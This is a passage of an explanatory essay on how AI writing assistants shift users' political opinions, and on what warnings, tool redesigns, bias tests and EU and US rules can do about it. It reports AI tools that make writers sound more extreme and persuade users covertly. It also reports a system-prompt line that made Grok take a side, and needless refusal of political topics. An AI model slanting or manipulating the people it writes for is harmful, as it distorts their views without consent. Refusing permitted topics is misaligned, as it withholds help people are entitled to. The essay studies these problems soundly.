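Röttger and colleagues gave writers much more specific information. In late 2025, they repeated their study of AI-written opinion paragraphs with 669 new writers. Most saw a pop-up that they had to acknowledge before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. Of these writers, 154 read that AI tends to make people seem more extreme in their political opinion and less open to changing their views, the two effects that earlier participants had disliked most. Another 160 read about two welcome effects, clarity and relevance, and 185 read about all four. The rest saw no pop-up.

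None of the three versions of the pop-up reliably changed what writers did. Without a pop-up, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI paragraph in 57.8% of cases.

Röttger and colleagues asked why people approve text with effects they say they don't want. Writers might not know about these effects, or they might accept them to get a clearer paragraph. Telling writers about the effects made no reliable difference, so the researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

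That conclusion is right about only one kind of ignorance. The writers had learned that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but not whether it had done so in the paragraph in front of them. A writer could believe the warning, reread the paragraph, recognise their own opinion in it and decide it was fine. In Wilson and Brekke's terms, they knew the direction of the influence but not its size. The null result is therefore consistent with writers accepting a trade-off, but also with writers who would have objected if they had been able to see the change.

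Researchers could test whether writers lack information or accept the trade-off by showing them how readers judged both texts. For example, a writer might learn that readers placed them at 62 out of 100 based on their own paragraph and at 71 based on the AI one. If writers then started editing the AI paragraph, they had lacked information, but if they still approved it, they were accepting the trade-off.

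The study also doesn't rule out a modest effect. Each writer handled three paragraphs, giving roughly 500 per group. Even if these were independent, the difference between two groups' editing rates would be uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, so the researchers could easily have missed a rise from 23% to 28%. Such a rise wouldn't matter very much in practice, because writers would still use nearly three-quarters of the paragraphs exactly as the AI model wrote them.

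Warnings have failed with inline suggestions too, according to press reports on the 2026 follow-up to the essay experiment.

### Warnings that made chatbots less persuasive

The evidence is more encouraging for chatbots that argue openly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested short warnings in several preregistered experiments. The outcome in the first, which had 1,992 participants, combined their attitudes with a real-money donation decision. The researchers then pooled 32 estimates from every study they had run on such warnings, so the result can't reflect only the successes they chose to publish. Without a warning, the conversations moved people by an average of 8.4 points, though the confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 16.3.

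Telling people which way a chatbot leans can also make it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), some participants read a short message implying that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct one of their false beliefs. They changed that belief 28% less than people who had read a neutral message, and they argued back more. In the policy message experiment, a 28% reduction would have been about 2.7 points, more than the AI label could plausibly have removed.

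These warnings may succeed where the pop-ups failed because users can see which way a chatbot is trying to influence them. If it argues for a tax cut, they know from its first message and can resist by disagreeing. When grey text appears in Ana's post, she has no opponent to disagree with. Motivation probably matters too. People dislike being persuaded by the other party, while the UK writers were reading about the side effects of a tool whose work most of them preferred to their own.

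The experiments differ in other ways, including what they measured, so this is only a plausible explanation. A direct test would give the same warning to people who debate a chatbot and to people who ask a chatbot with the same slant for help.

*Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing* (Kenyon and Beaulac, 2014) argues that teaching people facts about biases does not reliably make them less biased, though longer training might do more than a warning. People can know that a bias is common, and even that they are prone to it, without believing that it is affecting them now. Asking themselves "Am I being fair?" can make matters worse if it leaves them more confident that they are.

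*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that AI literacy courses should let people experience AI failures instead of only hearing about them. It draws on William McGuire's 1961 inoculation theory, which holds that practice against weak versions of an argument builds resistance to stronger ones, much as a vaccine does. The paper cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which this resistance extended to arguments the training hadn't covered. It also cites a campaign that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users. However, those videos covered techniques such as scapegoating and emotional language, and an accurate summary can leave out half the arguments without using either technique.

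Kenyon and Beaulac think the most effective method is to consider alternatives, such as how things might have turned out differently. This seems better suited to AI tools than a general warning, because it can supply the considerations that a slanted tool left out. If Ana were asked to list three reasons a supporter might give for the lane, she might remember her nephew. But Kenyon and Beaulac warn that people rarely do this well without someone to guide them, and a biased person may struggle to think of good alternatives.

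### When people distrust the wrong things

In the political bias experiment, ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful. The message about its bias therefore weakened the effect of an accurate correction, and people who read it kept more of a false belief. Anyone could try to discredit an accurate chatbot in the same way, since the message only has to be believable.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubted labelled headlines even when they were true or written by a human, because readers assumed that AI had done all the work. With the same label, a journalist who used AI to tidy a sentence might lose as much trust as a website that publishes unchecked AI-written articles.

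Labeling some text may also make readers too trusting of text without a label. The same paper describes earlier research on fact-checking, in which labels on some false news stories made people more inclined to believe the false stories without labels. AI labels might have the same effect. If AI wrote 50 of 100 posts and a platform labels 30 of them, 20 of the 70 unlabeled posts are still AI-written. A reader who assumes that every unlabeled post has a human author will be wrong 29% of the time.

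### Explaining the influence afterwards

Researchers who slant a tool normally debrief their participants, and this worked when Costello and colleagues had AI models promote conspiracy theories. But telling people that the information was worthless isn't always enough. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people made-up scores for telling real suicide notes from invented ones. After the researchers revealed that the scores were random, people given high scores still rated their own ability higher than people given low scores did. Debriefing worked much better when the researchers also explained this tendency to hold on to discredited beliefs.

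*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* found that awareness training and counter-speech (arguments against the original claim) helped people let go of beliefs based on retracted misinformation. Simply telling people about the influence may do less. Wilson and colleagues warned one group only after its members had estimated the number of doctors, then let them revise their answers. The average fell from 745 but was still far too high.

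Debriefing also requires knowing what the slant was. Researchers know because they created it, but the company behind an ordinary writing assistant may not know which way it leans on bike lanes, so it couldn't tell Ana. By the time anyone found out, her neighbours would already have read the post.

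## Corrections inside the tool and rules for its makers

With a warning, Ana still has to work out how far her editor has shifted the opinion in her post and undo the change herself. The company that makes the editor could instead reduce the slant before she sees any text. Röttger and colleagues tried two ways of doing this after their pop-up warnings made no reliable difference.

### Choosing among several drafts

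Röttger and colleagues tested two ways to stop AI from making writers seem more extreme, one of the effects writers had disliked most. They recruited 769 new UK writers in December 2025 and January 2026. As before, each person wrote about three political propositions, and an AI model also wrote a paragraph on each from their bullet points. The model worked normally for one proposition and received an extra instruction for another. For the third, software chose the model's paragraph from several drafts. Another 2,543 readers rated the results.

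The extra instruction was a 113-word request not to distort the writer's stance, preceded by an explanation that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this. AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it. The difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.08), and even if it was real, more than four-fifths of the effect remained.

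To choose among drafts, the researchers trained two versions of GPT-4.1 on readers' ratings from the main study. One predicts where readers will place the writer of a given paragraph, from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). The other uses the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would place the writer's own paragraph. The AI model produced two sets of five drafts, and the software gave each draft a penalty:

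penalty = w × |δ|, where δ = |s − 50| − |t − 50|

Here s is the draft's predicted stance and t is the predicted stance of the writer's own paragraph. If δ is positive, the draft sounds more extreme than the writer would have, and w is 0.688, the share of earlier writers who objected to seeming more extreme. Otherwise w is 0.448, the share who objected to seeming more moderate. The writer gets the draft with the lowest penalty.

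Suppose the software predicts that readers would place Ana's own post at 38, and it has five drafts to choose from:

| Draft's predicted stance | Distance from 38 | δ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | +18 | 12.4 |
| 29 | 9 | +9 | 6.2 |
| 35 | 3 | +3 | 2.1 |
| 42 | 4 | −4 | 1.8 |
| 63 | 25 | +1 | 0.7 |

The draft at 35 is closest to Ana's stance of 38, but it ranks below the one at 42 because the formula penalises exaggeration more heavily than understatement. The draft at 63 ranks highest, even though it supports the lane, because the formula compares only how far each text is from the midpoint, and 63 is just one point further from 50 than 38 is. This should rarely matter for people with strong opinions, since a model is unlikely to turn their notes into an argument for the other side. For someone near the middle, the software could first discard any draft on the opposite side of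 the midpoint from their stance.

The predictions are also rough. On new texts, they were off by an average of 6 points for paragraphs and 9 for bullet points, so the software can't reliably identify which of the drafts at 35 and 42 is closer to Ana's view. Some of these errors cancel out over many paragraphs, and on average the method reduced the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4.

But writers liked the results less, preferring the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% when the model worked normally. The AI still made them seem more confident, clear and knowledgeable, but the gain shrank by about 27% for confidence and clarity and by 17% for knowledge. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to make such a change, since it makes their product less popular.

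The trade-off may be less severe than it looks. The researchers asked the model for several drafts at once, which tends to produce less typical text, and they gave no group a draft picked at random from those sets. Some of the drop in popularity and some of the improvement could therefore come from how the model wrote the drafts rather than how the software chose among them. The software also chose drafts to match the impression that a writer's own paragraph would have given. A tool could instead ask Ana to rate her support for the lane and match that rating, which doesn't depend on how well she writes.

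### Changing when and how suggestions appear

Designers can also change how people receive the text without changing the text itself. Most experiments on such changes measured which suggestions people accepted or how they felt about the finished text, not what they believed afterwards.

The 2026 follow-up to the social media essay experiment did measure beliefs. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, inline suggestions shifted attitudes more than similar static text. This suggests that a slant does more than bring certain ideas to mind, though people may simply have read the static text less carefully. The result gives designers a reason to move suggestions away from the cursor.

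Bhat and colleagues propose something similar but have not tested it. They would show inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is already clear. Suggestions that might change the topic or stance would appear less often, in a sidebar.

An AI editor could also wait until the writer asks for help. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), 176 people wrote an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter with an editor that offered suggestions only on request. They still felt less ownership of the AI-assisted texts than of the email, by about 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. Nobody got automatic suggestions, so it's unclear whether waiting for a request helped. When the suggestions imitated the writer's own style, people felt more ownership but used more AI text, so a writer's sense of ownership is not a reliable measure of how much the tool contributed. In Fisher and colleagues' study,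 the slanted chatbots also helped only when asked, yet people's opinions shifted.

A limit on requests might make people use them more carefully. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) gave eight students unlimited use of a chatbot and another eight only three short answers of general guidance. Five students in the limited group would have submitted the essay as their independent work, compared with two in the unlimited group. A gap this large would arise by chance about three times in ten. The essay asked whether students should choose courses that interest them over courses likely to lead to jobs. The researchers compared the writing and the students' sense of authorship, but not changes in their opinions on that question.

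Delaying AI advice gives people time to think for themselves. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews experiments in which people had to commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's, or got the AI's advice only after another interruption. These delays reduced over-reliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explaining the advice did. But three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people assessed whether psychiatric patients might become violent.

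Other experiments give reason to doubt that committing first protects people's opinions. Glickman and Sharot's participants and some of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment gave their own answers first, but the AI still influenced both groups. A delay may help people think of more ideas without making them harder to persuade.

An editor can also make people explain their choices. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had GPT-4.1 write eight suggestions for each student's data analysis proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Students who had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who only had to choose. The two groups accepted sound suggestions at similar rates (86% and 81%). The main comparison included 129 students,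 and many of the justifications were superficial.

This is a good result for errors, but a slanted suggestion may not contain any. Ana could accept a suggested sentence about parking and truthfully justify it by writing, "The lane would remove parking spaces." Writing that justification might even strengthen the slant's effect, because people can persuade themselves with arguments they put into their own words. It might be better to ask her what the suggestion leaves out.

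Some tools present several sides of an issue. In *What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?* (2026), three AI personas responded to a writer's first reaction. One participant described talking with the AI until it "produced a viewpoint I thought I could adopt", then pasting that viewpoint into the draft. More viewpoints give a writer more choice, but the writer may still pick one from the tool's list instead of forming an opinion. Kumar and colleagues' experiment with two assistants measured the variety of people's ideas, not their beliefs. In the search experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, a one-sided summary shifted attitudes even though the rest of the page was balanced.

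Visible edits would help most when AI revises a finished text. If Ana's editor had struck through "perhaps" in red, she could have seen that her opinion had become firmer. In *TreeWriter* (2026), writers said highlighted changes helped them compare versions, but many still accepted suggestions without looking closely, even when a confirmation box appeared. *AnchoredAI* (2025) found that when AI attached its comments to particular passages, writers changed a smaller share of their text and felt more ownership than they did with an ordinary chat window.

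Highlighting becomes less useful the more the AI changes. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) points out that one request can combine several intentions, and that individual words are hard to trace by comparing versions after a drastic revision. If AI writes a whole post from Ana's notes, every word is new. Highlighting also can't show her that readers will think she is more opposed to the lane than she is.

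### How developers test for political slant

A company can correct a slant in its model only if it can measure one. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
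- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Bias was greatest on emotionally charged questions, particularly those from the liberal side.

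OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because that estimate covers every kind of response, including recipes and computer code, the rate among political responses would be higher. If one response in 100 concerned politics, for example, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The test excludes web search, where the choice of sources can introduce a slant.

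Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests instead. For example, a model might have to argue for a Democratic healthcare policy and then for a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks whether both answers are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and produced these scores:

| Model | Even-handed | System prompt included |
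|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the scores, so they aren't a fair ranking of the models. Claude's prompt told it to be balanced, for instance, while GPT-5 had no prompt. All six models also date from 2025.

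When GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92% of the time, more often than human graders agreed with each other in a similar test (85%). But two AI graders can agree because they miss the same problems. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models differed most when grading Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

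A model can also do well on the paired test and still push people apart. If it writes an equally strong essay for each side, it is even-handed, but each user reads only one of the essays, which may not mention opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%. An assistant that flattered liberals and conservatives equally could also score high for even-handedness. OpenAI's test is better suited to detecting this, because it penalises a model for amplifying the user's stance.

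Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an independent study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Instructing a model not to take sides may be easier than making it preserve the exact strength of someone else's opinion, which the 113-word instruction failed to do.

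Users' ratings can reveal slants that people notice, but most participants in the essay experiment thought their slanted suggestions were reasonable. A company that relied on such ratings could make its tool seem neutral without making it less influential.

None of these tests covers improving a text that someone has already written. The audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues covered this, and it found reversals that a test of direct political questions could easily miss. Röttger and other colleagues have published IssueBench, which uses millions of realistic requests to measure how AI writing assistance treats political issues. Even these audits measure only a tool's output, so they can't show how much a slant changes users' opinions.

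### What a neutral tool would do

Anthropic admits that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and the possible definitions conflict. Suppose an AI tool must reduce the council's ten points about the bike lane, six for and four against, to five. A summary that matched the document would have three for and two against. If 80% of residents opposed the lane, a summary that matched public opinion would have one for and four against. Five points can't be split equally, and a summary with two on each side would make the case for the lane look weaker than it does in the council's document.

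Equal space is also misleading when the evidence is lopsided. A summary about raw milk that lists as many benefits as harms would look balanced but misrepresent what is known about its safety. OpenAI partly avoids this in its standard by asking for several perspectives only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", though someone still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) treats an AI tool's influence on people's opinions as acceptable if it resembles the effect of informed discussion. It compares opinion changes after 4,088 conversations with language models to those in deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens study an issue, discuss it with each other and answer the same questions before and after. About 44% of participants in the conversations said that talking to the model had changed their views, and participants' attitudes tended to move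 in similar directions to those in the polls. The polls also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but there was no evidence that the conversations did.

This standard allows opinions to change, which seems right for a tool people use to learn. But nobody has held a deliberative poll about Ana's street, and somebody also has to choose the briefing material for such a poll.

Neutrality has a clearer meaning for a rewriting tool, which should preserve the writer's opinion and add balance only if she asks for it. Ana wants her neighbours to understand that she is mildly against the lane, and she hasn't asked for both sides. A tool that added two arguments for the lane would misrepresent her as much as one that made her sound furious. An inline suggestion is harder to judge because it may appear before the writer has an opinion to preserve.

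### The European rules

The Oxford Internet Institute argues that neither the EU's AI Act nor its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, directly addresses how AI can shape opinions through drafting and editing. The details of the AI Act largely support this claim.

Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

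An accidental slant in Ana's editor would probably not meet these conditions, because a three-point change in her opinion isn't a decision and a forum post about a bike lane is unlikely to do significant harm. The ban can apply even without intent, since it covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those designed to do so. A lawyer might also argue that an influence Ana doesn't notice is subliminal, though she can read every suggestion. A hidden instruction to favour one side would come closer to meeting the conditions, because somebody would have written it on purpose, but the harm would still have to be significant.

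Article 50's transparency rules have applied since August 2026. Companies must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and must mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. An amendment gave generative systems already on the market a few more months to meet the marking requirement. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write published text on matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

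Little of this would help Ana. She already knows that she is using AI, and her post is personal. The marking duty also exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the meaning of what the user supplied. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models changed the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar, so a company might wrongly assume that its grammar tool is exempt. Even if the duty applied, the label would show that AI had helped, but not which opinion the AI's changes favored. Labels of that kind did little to reduce the effect of written policy messages.

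The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with manipulation more directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most advanced models for four major risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

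A popular writing tool reaches a large population, but an accidental slant isn't strategic. The assessment is more likely to cover how well a model can persuade people when told to than which side it favours when a user asks for help with a post. Signing is voluntary, and the commitments apply to the company that built the model, but a slant can also come from the product around it. For example, one line in X's instructions made Grok's explanations favour one side on abortion.

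### Neutrality in US government contracts

The United States has a rule on ideological neutrality that applies only to AI the federal government buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires these language models to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to obtain both information about how the models work and a way for users to report violations.

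Under the order, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a federal employee's writing assistant had a hidden instruction to oppose bike lanes, it might break the rule. A bias against bike lanes that came from the training text would not be intentional. An agency could still complain that the tool wasn't neutral, but the order doesn't specify how to measure neutrality. It also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so people who disagree about that example will probably disagree about what counts as neutral.

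The rule may still affect tools that the government doesn't buy, because companies often sell much the same model to everyone. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was promoting its political neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". This political pressure gives companies a reason to test how their models answer political questions, but less reason to test how they change a user's own post.

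To cover accidental slants, a rule would have to apply to what a tool does, whatever its maker intended. It might require a company to run 1,000 posts from each side of an issue through its rewriting tool before release and publish how many changed sides. If 20 posts in favour of bike lanes turned against them and 200 posts against turned in favour, the slant would be obvious even if nobody had planned it. Smaller shifts would need a finer measure, such as readers' ratings. A company that corrected them might find that people liked its tool less, as Röttger and colleagues did, but it would have less reason to fear losing users to a competitor if every company had to meet the same standard.
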